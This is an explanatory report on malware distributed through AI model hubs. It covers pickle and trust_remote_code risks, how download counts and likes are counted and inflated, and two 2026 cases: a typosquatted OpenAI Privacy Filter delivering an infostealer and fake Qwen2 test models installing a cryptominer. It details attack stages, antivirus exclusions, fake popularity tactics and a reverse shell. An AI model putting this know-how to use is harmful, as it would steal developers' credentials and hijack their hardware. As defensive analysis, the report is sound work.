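# Malicious models on Hugging Face, PyTorch Hub and TensorFlow Hub: how fake popularity and lookalike names win trust

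## How model hubs deliver models and count downloads

A model hub is a website and download service where people publish trained AI models for others to use. Developers who need to transcribe speech or sort customer emails seldom train their own model. They download one that someone else has trained and build it into their product, much as they would with ready-made software. The largest hub belongs to the company Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) traces its growth from a way to distribute two early language models, BERT and GPT-2, in 2019 to the main place for sharing models worldwide. In June 2026 it listed 2,977,069 models. PyTorch Hub is a far smaller collection for users of PyTorch, a widely used framework for building models. TensorFlow Hub is the equivalent for TensorFlow, a rival framework from Google.

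Anyone can open a Hugging Face account and publish, and attackers use this to upload harmful projects and make them look worth downloading. They may choose a name so close to a known one that people mistake it for the original (typosquatting), or raise the download count with automated requests (download inflation). Fake likes and a place on the trending list, which ranks projects currently drawing attention, also help. Whether these tactics work depends on what a computer does with a model after downloading it and on what the popularity figures measure.

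### From a name to a running model

A repository is one published project on a hub. Most of its size comes from the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which can take up many gigabytes and are often split across several files. A small settings file, usually config.json, describes how the model is built. Every repository also has a description page, called the model card, and some contain Python code. In a repository's address, such as openai/privacy-filter, the part before the slash is the namespace, the account or organisation that publishes it, and the part after is the model's name.

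Most developers load a model through Transformers, Hugging Face's own Python library. They write a single line containing the address, and the library does the rest:

1. It requests config.json from the hub and works out from it what kind of model the repository holds.

2. If the model has one of the common designs, Transformers already contains the code to run it. If not, the library needs Python files from the repository, and it is supposed to run them only if the developer has switched on a setting called trust_remote_code.

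3. It downloads the weights. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, a guide to the library, it takes files in the safetensors format where the repository has them. Otherwise it falls back on older formats, chiefly pickle.

4. It puts the weights in place and returns a working model to the developer's program. The files stay on the machine in a local store, the cache, for the next time.

The developer may never look at the repository's page. The address alone determines whose files are downloaded, and no step in the procedure checks that the publisher is the one the developer intended.

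### How using a model can run an attacker's code

The oldest of these problems is pickle, a Python file format that was long the default for PyTorch weights. *Pickle Scanning*, a page of Hugging Face's documentation, describes a pickle file as a stack of instructions that Python carries out in order when it opens the file. Most of the instructions only rebuild data, but one kind imports a function by name, and another calls that function with input from the file. An attacker can't store a new function in a pickle but doesn't need to, because Python has built-in functions that run any text as a program, and the file can hold that text as ordinary data. The code runs while the file is opening, before the developer has used the model. In a harmless demonstration on the same page, the file prints a message and then returns exactly the data the user expected, so a victim might not notice anything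 wrong. Newer versions of PyTorch by default open weight files in a restricted mode that permits only a short list of functions. Older versions don't do this by default, and not every other program that reads pickles does.

The danger of trust_remote_code is obvious, since the setting exists to run other people's code. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* that early neural networks consisted of standard layers, which a settings file could describe in full. Newer ones often have custom parts, which every user would have to rebuild without the accompanying code. Their example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose repository holds a Python file that defines its configuration. Once the developer switches the setting on, such files run with the same privileges as any other program on the machine,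 so they can read documents and saved passwords or connect to a stranger's server.

Among 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, Siddiq and colleagues found 36,697 with custom code, or 1.74%. This is a share of repositories, not downloads, so it gives little idea of how often developers have to choose whether to run such code. They describe three ways an attacker could exploit custom code. The attacker could copy a legitimate model, alter its code and publish the result as an improved version. The attacker could also take over a trusted publisher's account, in which case even a careful check of the name would not help. Finally, the attacker could tamper with the code in transit or in a cached copy, while the original repository stays clean. Siddiq and colleagues also expect a high download count to make users more likely to ignore warnings, but they assumed this in their threat model and did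 not measure it.

The last route does not need a loading library. The publisher writes the model card, which can include instructions to download the repository and run a script. That script can do anything the reader's account permits, regardless of the format of the weights or the trust_remote_code setting. Many legitimate repositories include setup scripts, so the request does not look odd.

A pickle file requires only that somebody load the model, while a script requires a person to read and follow an instruction. Attackers gain more from looking popular when the attack depends more on a person's consent.

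### What safetensors prevents

Hugging Face developed safetensors as a replacement for pickle. A safetensors file stores only numbers and descriptive data, so opening one cannot run code. After an outside security audit, reported in EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, Transformers began to install safetensors by default. Loading a model's weights from a safetensors file avoids the risk of pickle, but the format has no effect on the other files in the repository.

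A model's settings file can be dangerous, as well as its Python files and setup scripts. In 2026 the security company Pluto Security described a flaw in Transformers that let a crafted config.json make an ordinary load fetch and run an attacker's code, without a warning and even with trust_remote_code switched off. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists every version before 5.3.0 as vulnerable. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace transformers via config injection* limits the flaw to versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x on machines that also had an add-on package called kernels. The narrower range is probably right, since Pluto traces the exploitable code to the release that introduced it. By Pluto's dates, users were exposed from 29 August 2025 to 4 March 2026, but this doesn't show how many attackers used the flaw.

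Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, had a similar flaw. According to GCVE's *PYSEC-2026-41*, another database entry, versions before 0.38.0 could run a repository's code even with trust_remote_code off, and still return a working model. The fix moved the check to the one point that all such code must pass through.

The CERT Coordination Center's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026) describes a third, milder flaw, in versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1. In one loading function, the library copied a repository's Python file to the user's disk before asking for consent. It did not run the file without consent, but the copy stayed on disk even if the user refused, and a later load from the same cache might have picked it up. Hugging Face had issued no fix when the center published its note on 1 September 2026. So trust_remote_code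 does protect users, but it has had repeated flaws, and confirming that the weights are in safetensors is only one of the checks a careful user should make.

The safetensors format does not protect against training-data poisoning, in which an attacker adds corrupted examples to the data a model learns from so that it later misbehaves, perhaps only on certain inputs. The damage is in the model's weights, which a safetensors file stores like any others. Repository poisoning means publishing or altering a hub repository so that it harms the people who use it. The attacker doesn't need access to anyone's training data, and the repository doesn't need to contain a working model. The two can overlap, for example when someone uploads a deliberately corrupted model under a trusted-looking name.

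A flagged model is one that a scanner has marked as unsafe or suspicious. It may be harmless, so statistics on flagged models don't count malicious ones. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, which announces a scanning partner, notes that code found inside model weights "is not always malicious". Siddiq and colleagues ran Bandit, a tool that looks for risky habits in Python code, on the 36,697 repositories with custom code, and it reported at least one weakness in 2,824 of them. Those findings don't show that the repositories are malicious, since 78% of everything Bandit reported on Hugging Face was a low-severity warning about "assert" statements, which programmers write to catch their own mistakes.

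### What counts as a download

A repository may hold dozens of files, so counting requests for all of them could record one person's download many times. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the company avoids this by counting requests only for certain files, called query files. By default, these are config.json or one of a few similar settings files, but some software libraries have their own rule. Every web request for a query file counts as a download, including GET requests, which fetch the file, and HEAD requests, which retrieve only information about it, such as its size.

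A download in this sense is a recorded file request. It may not involve the model's weights, and it does not show that anyone ran the model. Hugging Face has a special rule for GGUF, a format for running language models on one's own computer. It counts every GGUF file because each one is complete in itself and includes a chat template, the pattern software uses to lay out a conversation for the model. Hugging Face acknowledges that a user who copies a whole repository with several GGUF files is counted several times.

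The figure labelled "downloads" covers the last 30 days, and a separate figure covers all time. At least one researcher mistook the 30-day figure for a total and asked in the forum thread *Model download statistics* why it had shrunk overnight for one of OpenAI's speech models. The reply pointed out that the count covers a moving 30-day window.

Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* says that the figures organisations receive about their own repositories "are not deduplicated by user", so repeated requests from one user count. For datasets, Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats* says that everything one internet address fetches from a dataset within five minutes counts as one download. The rules for models include no such merging and no exception for automated traffic.

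Restarting a program on the same machine may add to a model's download count, even if the program doesn't download a new copy. According to Hugging Face's *Environment variables*, a page of settings for the company's download software, the software contacts the hub at each load to check for a newer version, even when the file is already in the cache. Under the counting rule, that contact could count as a download. This is an inference from two pages of documentation, and Hugging Face does not state it.

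Take a small company with ten test servers. Whenever a programmer changes the product, one of the servers starts from an empty disk, fetches the model and runs the tests. Suppose that each server does this 30 times a day and that each fetch produces one counted request. That makes 300 downloads a day and 9,000 in 30 days, all from one team that has settled on one model. The same traffic looks very different under other rules:

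| Counting rule | Downloads in 30 days |
|---|---|
| Every request counts (Hugging Face's public rule for models) | 9,000 |
| One per internet address in five minutes (the rule for datasets), each server with its own address and its fetches spread over the day | 9,000 |
| The dataset rule, if all ten servers share an address and fetch at the same moments | 900 |
| One per user per day, each server counting as a user | 300 |
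| One per user per day, the whole team counting as one user | 30 |

Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, applied the rule of one download per user per day to the company's internal records to avoid counting repetitive automatic processes as adoption. They call the public figures less precise than this internal data. A later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* credits the rule to Hugging Face's application team. The company therefore has a better measure than the one it displays. In the example above, the displayed figure is 30 to 300 times higher than the one this rule gives.

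Nine thousand is also a lot by the hub's standards. When Longpre and colleagues left out every model with fewer than 200 downloads over its whole life, 851,000 of 1.88 million remained. More than half of all models, in other words, had never reached 200. (The comparison flatters the test servers somewhat, since the 200 come from the stricter count.)

In one well-known case of such traffic, automated tests for vLLM, a program for running language models, kept downloading a small model called OPT-125M, which hardly anyone otherwise used. Longpre and colleagues found that old software of this kind gives models from before 2023 a disproportionate share of raw downloads. To correct for this, they counted a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. This filter works well for studying the rise and fall of honest models, but it would do little against malicious repositories,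 which are usually new enough for all their downloads to pass.

Lambert and Brand (2026), who tracked about 1,500 leading language models for *The ATOM Report*, also warn that test systems, bots and repeated fetching inflate download totals, especially for small models. They note that the totals can understate use too, because a company may download a model once, copy it to its own servers and use it for millions of customers, while the hub records a single download. Even so, they found that downloads agreed closely with their other evidence of use, such as traffic on a service that runs open models for paying customers. This agreement is reasonable support for using the count to measure large trends among famous models, but much weaker support for using it to judge one unfamiliar repository, where a single busy team could account for the entire figure.

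An outsider has no good way to tell whether a model's downloads came from ten servers or nine thousand people. Organisations that pay for Hugging Face's highest plan could tell from a log of individual requests, which records the country, the type of request and a scrambled identifier for each user or address. But the log covers only what the organisation itself has published, so a developer looking at somebody else's model sees only a download count.

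Even the all-time download count can be unreliable. In June 2026, a user who recorded it daily reported in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* that it was falling for several prominent models. The count for Qwen3.5-4B dropped from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days. Other users wondered whether Hugging Face was removing bot traffic. A Hugging Face staff member replied only that the issue was known and the team was working on it, so the cause remains unclear.

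### Likes and the trending list

A like is a user's click of approval, so it is more deliberate than most downloads. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what popular Hugging Face models have in common, found that likes and monthly downloads were only loosely related, with a rank correlation of 0.36 across 66,909 models. A correlation of 1 would mean that both rank the models in the same order, and 0 would mean that the rankings are unrelated. A repository with many downloads and hardly any likes is therefore not unusual, and the mismatch alone is poor evidence of fraud.

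The trending list probably reaches more people than either figure, because visitors see it by default. In June 2026, the hub's main page of models was sorted by "Trending". Hugging Face has published detailed rules for counting downloads, down to the file names, but it seems not to have published a comparable account of how it ranks trending models. In the forum thread *What Factors Determine the "Trending" Sort on Hugging Face Models?*, a user asked whether recent downloads, likes or updates played a part. The only answer came from another user, who supposed that the criteria were "probably not publicized".

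On the June page, a text-recognition model with 14,900 downloads ranked directly above another from the same publisher with 287, and each had 16 likes. Downloads are unlikely to explain why the two ranked so close together, but recent likes may be the reason. Two models on one day are weak evidence, though, and nobody outside Hugging Face can say how much weight each signal carries or whether the company discounts activity that looks automated.

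## The fake OpenAI Privacy Filter that topped the trending list, May 2026

On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found malware in Open-OSS/privacy-filter, a Hugging Face repository that imitated a real OpenAI model. The repository reached first place on the trending list and showed about 244,000 downloads before Hugging Face took it down. Almost everything known about the attack comes from one report, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). HiddenLayer sells security products for AI systems, so it gains from alarming cases, but it published enough detail for readers to check some of its conclusions.

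### The original and the copy

OpenAI released the real model, Privacy Filter, on 22 April 2026, as Bloomberg Tax reported in *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). The model finds and masks personal information in text, such as names, addresses and account numbers, as well as passwords and the secret keys that programs use to log in to online services. According to OpenAI, it is small enough to run on a user's own machine, so the unmasked text never has to leave that machine. The model therefore appealed to developers who handled sensitive data and wanted to download a model instead of using one online.

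OpenAI put the model on Hugging Face as openai/privacy-filter, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and republish it. Users often republish altered or compressed versions of open models, so a second privacy-filter under another namespace would not have looked strange. The attackers kept the model's name and changed only the namespace, to Open-OSS. OpenAI had used "OSS", a common abbreviation for open-source software, in the name of an earlier model family, gpt-oss. A hurried reader could have taken Open-OSS for a branch of OpenAI, or for volunteers who repackage open models.

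HiddenLayer found that the attackers had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including a link to a longer PDF on OpenAI's site. A cautious reader who followed the link would have reached a genuine document dated 22 April (OpenAI, 2026). It confirmed that the model existed, but not that this repository contained it.

The copy differed from the original only in an instruction that the attack depended on. Readers were told to download the whole repository and run start.bat on Windows or loader.py on Linux and macOS.

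### From the setup script to the infostealer

HiddenLayer divides the attack into six stages:

1. **The page.** A developer finds the repository, perhaps through the trending list, and follows the instruction to run a script.

2. **The loader.** The file loader.py first prints made-up training progress and creates an artificial dataset, so that it looks like a program starting a model. It then calls a function whose name suggests a check that the files are intact. In fact the function fetches a short text from a public note-sharing website and passes it to PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands.

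3. **The hidden command.** PowerShell carries out the text as a command, without opening a window that the user could see.

4. **The second script.** The command downloads another script from a server with a name that imitates a service for analysing cryptocurrency transactions.

5. **The preparation.** This script asks for administrator rights, downloads the final program and adds it to the list of files that Microsoft Defender, the antivirus software built into Windows, ignores. It starts the program through a scheduled task disguised as the updater for Microsoft's Edge browser, and then deletes the task.

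6. **The theft.** The final program, about one megabyte in size, is an infostealer, malware that collects passwords, session cookies and wallet keys and sends them to the attacker.

The infostealer searched Chrome, Firefox and related browsers, the chat program Discord, cryptocurrency wallets and selected files, and took a screenshot of every monitor. Session cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in to a website, are especially useful to a thief because whoever holds one can often enter the account without a password or a second-factor code. The program also checked for signs that a security researcher was studying it in a virtual machine, and tried to disable two Windows features that help security software spot malware.

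The attack worked only on Windows. On Linux and macOS the command failed and loader.py hid the error. The instructions for those systems may have served only to make the project look normal.

HiddenLayer found that the scheduled task ran once, with the highest privileges, and disappeared before any restart could trigger it again. This contradicts CSO Online's *Malicious Hugging Face model masquerading as OpenAI release hits 244K downloads* (2026), which reported that the task "established persistence", meaning that the malware would survive a restart. An infostealer doesn't need to stay on a machine, because stolen passwords work until their owner changes them. HiddenLayer therefore advised anyone who had run the files on Windows to wipe the computer and replace every password and key stored on it. It also warned them not to log in to anything from that machine before wiping it.

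### Why the attackers used ordinary scripts

The attackers put their code in scripts, though they could have hidden it in a pickle file of weights. They have not explained why, but the advantages are fairly clear. A script that the user runs by hand is unaffected by safetensors or PyTorch's limits on pickles, and a scan of the weight files would not find it.

Scripts also let the attackers keep the malware out of the repository. The file loader.py contained only code to fetch an instruction from elsewhere. Someone who examined every file could have found the suspicious function, but not the infostealer. HiddenLayer points out that the attackers could switch to different malware by editing the note on the note-sharing website, without changing the repository.

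Many companies scan their software for unsafe components. Sakshi Grover, an analyst at the market research firm IDC, told CSO Online that the scanning tools were designed for lists of dependencies, software libraries and packaged applications. She considers them "far less effective" at finding a malicious loader in a repository that otherwise looks legitimate. This is her opinion, not a test result, but it fits the case. MEXC's *Counterfeit Privacy Filter model reached top trending before takedown* (2026), a reposted news article, adds that developers expected to find setup scripts in the real repository.

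The attack worked only if someone decided to run the script. A developer who hesitated would have looked for reassurance in the page's professional description, link to OpenAI, hundreds of likes, very high download count and first place on the trending list. The description and link were easy to copy, but the attackers had to obtain the popularity some other way.

### The fake likes

The repository gained 667 likes in under 18 hours, or about one every 97 seconds. HiddenLayer sorted the accounts behind them by the form of their names:

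| Form of the account name | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First name, hyphen, surname, three digits | 504 | 75.6% |
| Adjective, noun, four digits | 153 | 22.9% |
| Anything else | 10 | 1.5% |

Of the 667 accounts, 657 (98.5%) had usernames that followed one of two patterns, as they would if a program had generated them from word lists. A real person might also choose a first name, a surname and three digits, so one such name doesn't show that an account is fake, but people usually choose usernames in many different ways. HiddenLayer did not publish the same breakdown for a legitimate repository, which would have shown how common the patterns are among ordinary users. Even so, it is hard to think of an innocent explanation for so large a share.

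HiddenLayer also found that some of the accounts followed another Hugging Face user, anthfu, who had published nearly identical malware two weeks earlier. People who really liked a privacy tool would have had little reason to follow anthfu. HiddenLayer does not say how many of the accounts did, but the follows and the account names together make it very likely that most of the likes were fake.

It is unclear from the likes who operated the accounts. The attackers may have created the accounts themselves or paid someone who already had hundreds for hire.

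*How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?* (2025) examined how much effort it takes to fake the popularity of open-source software. It ranks measures based on user accounts as the hardest to fake, because an attacker has to automate account creation and break the platform's rules. It concludes that faking them still seems possible with enough money or technical skill. Likes on Hugging Face are one such measure, and whoever promoted Open-OSS/privacy-filter evidently faked hundreds of them.

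### The download count

The fake repository's 244,000 or so downloads in 18 hours average about 13,600 an hour. The true average was somewhat higher, since HiddenLayer wrote "under 18 hours". At 13,600 an hour, the repository would have passed 9,000 downloads in about 40 minutes, while the imaginary company with ten test servers needed 30 days to reach that number.

In the first version of its report, on 7 May, HiddenLayer called the downloads "likely artificially inflated". In the 8 May version, it said that both downloads and likes were "almost certainly" inflated. By then it had added an analysis of the accounts behind the likes, but it published no similar analysis of the downloads. It did not say how many internet addresses the downloads came from, in which countries, or what kinds of request they were. Hugging Face should be able to find this out from its records, but it has not published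 them.

The evidence that the downloads were inflated is therefore circumstantial but good. Test servers and old software repeatedly load well-established models, but this repository was less than a day old and had no such traffic. Someone had also faked the likes, which require accounts. Downloads are easier to fake because anybody can download a public model without an account, so it would be odd to fake only the likes.

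On the other hand, first place on the trending list brings real visitors, and some of them surely downloaded the repository. Automatic systems that copy or examine popular models may have added more downloads. The evidence indicates that automated requests produced much of the count, but it isn't enough to work out the share. heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* cautiously attributed "a portion" of the downloads to the attackers.

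### Download inflation on npm

The technique of inflating download counts is older than the attacks on model hubs. It works because download services can't easily distinguish between requests from people, companies' test servers and attackers' programs, and many don't try to.

Most of the documented history concerns npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages (ready-made pieces of software). In 2014, npm's *numeric precision matters* described the registry's download counts as "naïve by design". They include every successful request for a package file, whether from a programmer, a build server, a mirror (a server that keeps a copy of the registry) or a robot that collects packages for analysis. The registry's operators argued that filtering out robots was difficult and never fully accurate, and that some automated traffic was a useful sign of real use. They recommended the counts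 as a rough guide to popularity and warned that they did not represent a number of users.

*SpellBound* (2020), a study of lookalike package names, found that most packages on npm and on PyPI, its Python equivalent, received fewer than 350 downloads a week, including downloads by bots. Even a modest number of fake downloads therefore makes a package stand out.

In 2021 the developer Andy Richardson showed how easily one person could exploit this. *How I exploited NPM downloads... and why you shouldn't trust them* describes how he got a package with no users to just under a million downloads a week without spending any money. In his comparison, the package had about 800,000 weekly downloads, while @prisma/engines, a component of a widely used database tool, had about 100,000. The false downloads also gave his package a higher popularity score on npm than @prisma/engines. But his package had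 no stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, and @prisma/engines had 264, so anyone who compared downloads with stars could have noticed that something was wrong. The promoters of Open-OSS/privacy-filter avoided this weakness by faking likes as well.

Attackers were inflating download counts by April 2025, when the security company Safety found a malicious npm package named express-exp. Safety reported in *Russian Hackers Manipulate npm to Make Realistic Packages* (2025) that the package had 451,019 downloads on its first day and more than 4.5 million in the following week. The same publisher had released nine other packages with the same malware, and the most popular had 142 downloads in a week. Since all ten packages had the same publisher and purpose, a difference of more than 30,000 times is very unlikely to reflect real demand. This comparison is better evidence of inflation than anything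 HiddenLayer published about downloads on Hugging Face. Safety suspected a particular method of inflation but had not confirmed it.

A newer variant inflates download counts using mirrors and security scanners, which automatically fetch new versions of a package. Each fetch counts as a download. *Download pumping*, by the security company Tenable, describes a malicious package named ambar-src, whose publishers released 428 harmless versions in two hours. Three days later, the package had more than 30,000 downloads and a long release history, which made it look well maintained. The publishers added the malware only after that. In all, they released 724 versions, and the package reached around 50,000 downloads.

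Tenable tested the effect with its own packages and measured between 136 and 158 automatic downloads per version. ambar-src averaged only about 70 per version, so a real attack may gain fewer downloads than the tests did. Tenable also found that a method like Richardson's still worked in 2026, when it used one ordinary office laptop to add 17,000 downloads to a test package in about an hour.

| Case | Recorded downloads | Period | Average per hour |
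|---|---|---|---|
| Richardson's test package, npm | just under 1 million | one week | just under 6,000 |
| express-exp, npm | 451,019 | first day | 18,800 |
| ambar-src, npm | about 50,000 | three days | about 700 |
| Tenable's laptop test, npm | 17,000 | about one hour | about 17,000 |
| Open-OSS/privacy-filter, Hugging Face | about 244,000 | under 18 hours | at least 13,600 |

The download rate on Hugging Face was thus lower than the one Tenable achieved on npm with a single laptop. This answers the objection that nobody could have faked so many downloads in so short a time. It doesn't prove that the attackers worked in the same way, because Hugging Face counts downloads differently and may have defences it does not describe.

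The npm tests also make it less likely that scanners alone produced the download count. If scanners and mirrors download new Hugging Face repositories about as often as new npm package versions, they would account for a few hundred downloads. This is a rough estimate, because Hugging Face has not published a comparable figure.

Attackers can also borrow the popularity of a real project. MITRE, which catalogues methods of attack, cites a 2022 finding that npm and other registries did not check whether a package belonged to the GitHub project it named, so a malicious package could appear as popular as a well-known project. The fake Privacy Filter similarly borrowed OpenAI's reputation by linking to OpenAI's PDF.

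### Why 244,000 downloads are not 244,000 victims

Some press reports treated the download count as the number of infections. Fadilpašić, in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face*, wrote that the criminals had distributed the malware "to more than 240,000 computers". CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending, Delivered Rust Infostealer* (2026) estimated that 244,000 users had executed the script. HiddenLayer's report supports neither claim, since it gives no number of victims and describes the download count as almost certainly inflated.

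A recorded download could lead to a theft only if a person, rather than a program, downloaded the scripts and ran start.bat or loader.py on Windows. By default, Hugging Face counts a request for the settings file alone as a download, so a recorded download didn't necessarily include the scripts. Anyone not already working with administrator rights also saw a Windows permission prompt, which they could refuse.

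If one download in a hundred came from a person who copied the repository, and one in ten of those people ran the script on Windows, there would have been 244 victims. Both shares are invented, and nobody has published real ones, but they show how far the number of victims could be below the number of downloads. A few hundred victims would still be serious, since attackers might get each person's work passwords, access to their employer's servers and the contents of their cryptocurrency wallet.

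Other outlets were more careful with the download figure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* included HiddenLayer's warning about inflated downloads, and MEXC noted that the downloads were not confirmed infections and that nobody knew how many people had run the files. The inflated count still affected coverage after the repository was gone.

### The anthfu repositories and a possible link to npm

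The attackers had uploaded other malicious repositories to Hugging Face before Open-OSS/privacy-filter. HiddenLayer searched its own records of the site and found six under the account anthfu, all uploaded on 24 April. That was two days after OpenAI released the real Privacy Filter and 13 days before HiddenLayer discovered the fake one. None of the six imitated Privacy Filter. One was named DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the other five had names that advertised GGUF files, including supposed versions of the Chinese model Qwen3.6 and an "uncensored" model. The choice of GGUF suggests that the attackers were targeting people who run models at home, many of whom use Windows.

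Each of the six repositories contained a loader.py that did almost the same as the later one, and all of them fetched their instructions from the same online note. The shared address is the strongest evidence that one group was behind both accounts. Another criminal might copy a successful script but would be unlikely to leave in an address that sends victims to a competitor. The shared followers are weaker evidence, because two unconnected accounts that bought fake likes from the same seller would also have followers in common.

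HiddenLayer does not report downloads or likes for the anthfu repositories. If the repositories had few of either, they would be a useful comparison, like the nine neglected packages in the express-exp case. This would suggest that the attackers first tried the malware without much promotion and added the fake popularity later.

HiddenLayer concluded, more tentatively, that the campaign was "possibly linked" to an attack on npm. On 26 April, it saw the server that later delivered the infostealer hand out a different malicious program, which contacted a control server already known from the npm attack. Rizzo had described that attack for the security company Panther in *Sober Up! npm Typosquat Delivers Winos4.0 Implant via Multi-Stage PowerShell Dropper*. The attack installed Winos 4.0, a kit for controlling Windows computers remotely, through a package named trevlo, which posed as Express.js,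 a popular tool for building web servers.

Nobody has shown who was behind the repository. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the use of Winos 4.0, also known as ValleyRAT, "is exclusively attributed" to a Chinese hacking group called Silver Fox. Rizzo's report contradicts this. She acknowledges that earlier Winos 4.0 attacks have pointed to Chinese groups, but the kit is publicly available, so "tooling alone cannot support attribution". The link between Winos 4.0 and the fake Privacy Filter is even weaker, because it depends on a shared server, which could belong to a supplier who works for several criminals.

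If the same people did run both campaigns, they promoted them very differently. The trevlo package had 866 downloads in a month, and at the rate Tenable measured, automatic traffic from six or seven versions would account for all of them. One possible reason for the difference is that an npm package can run a script automatically during installation, as trevlo did, so the attackers didn't need to persuade anyone to start one. But a victim still has to choose the package, and the publishers of express-exp evidently thought a false count worth having even though their malware also ran on installation.

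### The takedown and the unexplained ranking

HiddenLayer published a short warning on the afternoon of 7 May, while the repository was still online. By early the next morning, Pacific time, it had updated the report to say that Hugging Face had confirmed a breach of its terms of service and removed the repository. A member of LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models at home, may also have reported it. *A privacy filter on Hugging Face was stealing data instead*, an article on the small news site TokenFeed, credits that member with identifying the malware and alerting Hugging Face and Microsoft, but doesn't make clear who was first.

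Taking down the repository protected new visitors but not people who already had a copy. The scripts on their computers could still fetch whatever the attackers put in the note for as long as it stayed online.

Hugging Face does not appear to have explained how the repository topped the trending list. MEXC's article of 13 May noted that neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI had issued a public statement. Because the ranking formula is not public, outsiders can't tell whether the fake likes alone were enough, whether downloads counted, or whether real visitors helped raise the repository's rank once it was on the list. heise online assumed that the attackers used automated downloads to climb the ranking, but no published evidence shows that downloads affect it.

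Hugging Face had probably heard of people using fake likes to promote their work two years before the fake Privacy Filter. In *Spam*, a Hugging Face discussion that seems to date from March 2024, Rowdy013 accused the owner of a Space, an app hosted on the site, of liking it from several accounts to get it onto the trending list. The owner apparently knew nothing about the accounts and asked how to ban them. Another participant, who seems to have worked for Hugging Face, promised to defend the Space against "inauthentic likes" for as long as necessary. In *Report*, a separate complaint, Alexandre-Numind said that bots were liking a model to boost its popularity. Neither complaint includes enough evidence to confirm its claim.

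## The fake Qwen2 test models, September and October 2026

In September 2026, four months after the fake Privacy Filter, an attacker began uploading fake test models to Hugging Face. Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts. The repositories posed as small test versions of Qwen2, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and installed a cryptominer, a program that uses the victim's hardware to earn cryptocurrency for the attacker. Antipov (2026) summarised Pluto's findings for the Russian news site SecurityLab in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*. He put the total at more than 32,000 downloads.

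By 28 October, 28,412 of those downloads had gone to one repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, which contained no model. There is much less evidence of real infections. A cryptocurrency wallet had received about $5,000, and nine machines had begun mining at the same moment.

### Why a test model makes a good disguise

Attackers often imitate something that people are eager to have. *Malicious DeepSeek‑R2 PyTorch Model Discovered Hosting XMRig Miner* (Peles, 2024) describes a miner hidden in a supposed DeepSeek-R2, the expected successor to a very popular model. (The article's date must be wrong, since it mentions DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025.) But a famous name also attracts people who know the real models. DeepSeek publishes its models as safetensors, so an experienced user might have been suspicious of the fake, which was an ordinary PyTorch file.

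Engineers use tiny test models to check that a newly installed server works, because a full-sized language model takes a long time to download and may fill a graphics card's memory. shibatch's *TinyStories Qwen2 2M (tinyqwen2m) GGUF & HF Validation Suite* provides a genuine Qwen2 model of this kind for testing inference engines, the programs that run models. Other test models have random weights and produce gibberish, which doesn't matter if the engineer only wants to see whether any text comes out.

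People therefore expect very little of such a model. If it fails to load, they may blame the new server. A small repository isn't suspicious, and the publisher's name hardly matters. Of the genuine test models, Xenova, a Hugging Face employee, published *tiny-random-Qwen2ForCausalLM* under an account for internal testing, but Jiqing published *tiny-random-qwen2* and yujiepan published *qwen2-tiny-random* from personal accounts. The name MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny fits in easily among these. It isn't really typosquatting, because there was no single well-known qwen2-tiny to confuse it with.

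The page for yujiepan's model showed no likes, which looks normal for a test model. The fake Privacy Filter, by contrast, needed likes to pass for an exciting release.

### From loading the model to mining

According to Antipov, the attacker targeted people who run models on graphics-card servers with Xinference or GPUStack. Xinference makes models available to other software over a network, and GPUStack manages a group of such servers and distributes models among them. Their users own the hardware that a cryptocurrency miner needs, and they may also keep valuable passwords and keys on it. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on exposed AI servers in which the intruders both mined cryptocurrency and collected login details.

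Attackers had targeted Xinference users before. NSFOCUS's *Xinference PyPI Supply Chain Poisoning Warning* describes three releases of the program itself that ran malicious code as soon as Python imported them. The maintainers withdrew them after a user asked about strange behaviour.

The fake Qwen2 attack relied on trust_remote_code, so the publisher didn't have to tamper with Xinference or GPUStack or find a flaw in them. In a repository with custom code, config.json contains an entry called auto_map that names the Python files defining the model, as ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) explains for a later attack. Transformers has to run those files before it can load the weights, because they define the model's layers. Any other instructions in the files run at the same time. The malware could therefore run before the library looked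 for weights, so qwen2-tiny didn't need any.

Leaving trust_remote_code off would have stopped this attack. By contrast, SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reported that the Transformers flaw Pluto disclosed in June bypassed the setting. A real Qwen2 model does not need trust_remote_code because Transformers already contains the model's code, so a request to switch it on for a Qwen2 test model was the best warning sign a user had. But an administrator may have switched it on for a whole server so that newer models with custom parts would work, in which case nobody would have had to approve it for this model. How often this happened is unknown.

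The script in qwen2-tiny installed the miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever it stopped. It also removed other criminals' miners, which would have competed for the same graphics cards. The attacker evidently expected some of the servers to be infected already.

Some versions also opened a reverse shell, which makes the server connect out to the attacker and accept commands over that connection. This gets around firewalls, which usually block incoming connections from strangers. Deleting the miner may leave this backdoor in place. Antipov passes on the advice to check the whole system and replace every password and key that could be accessed from the server.

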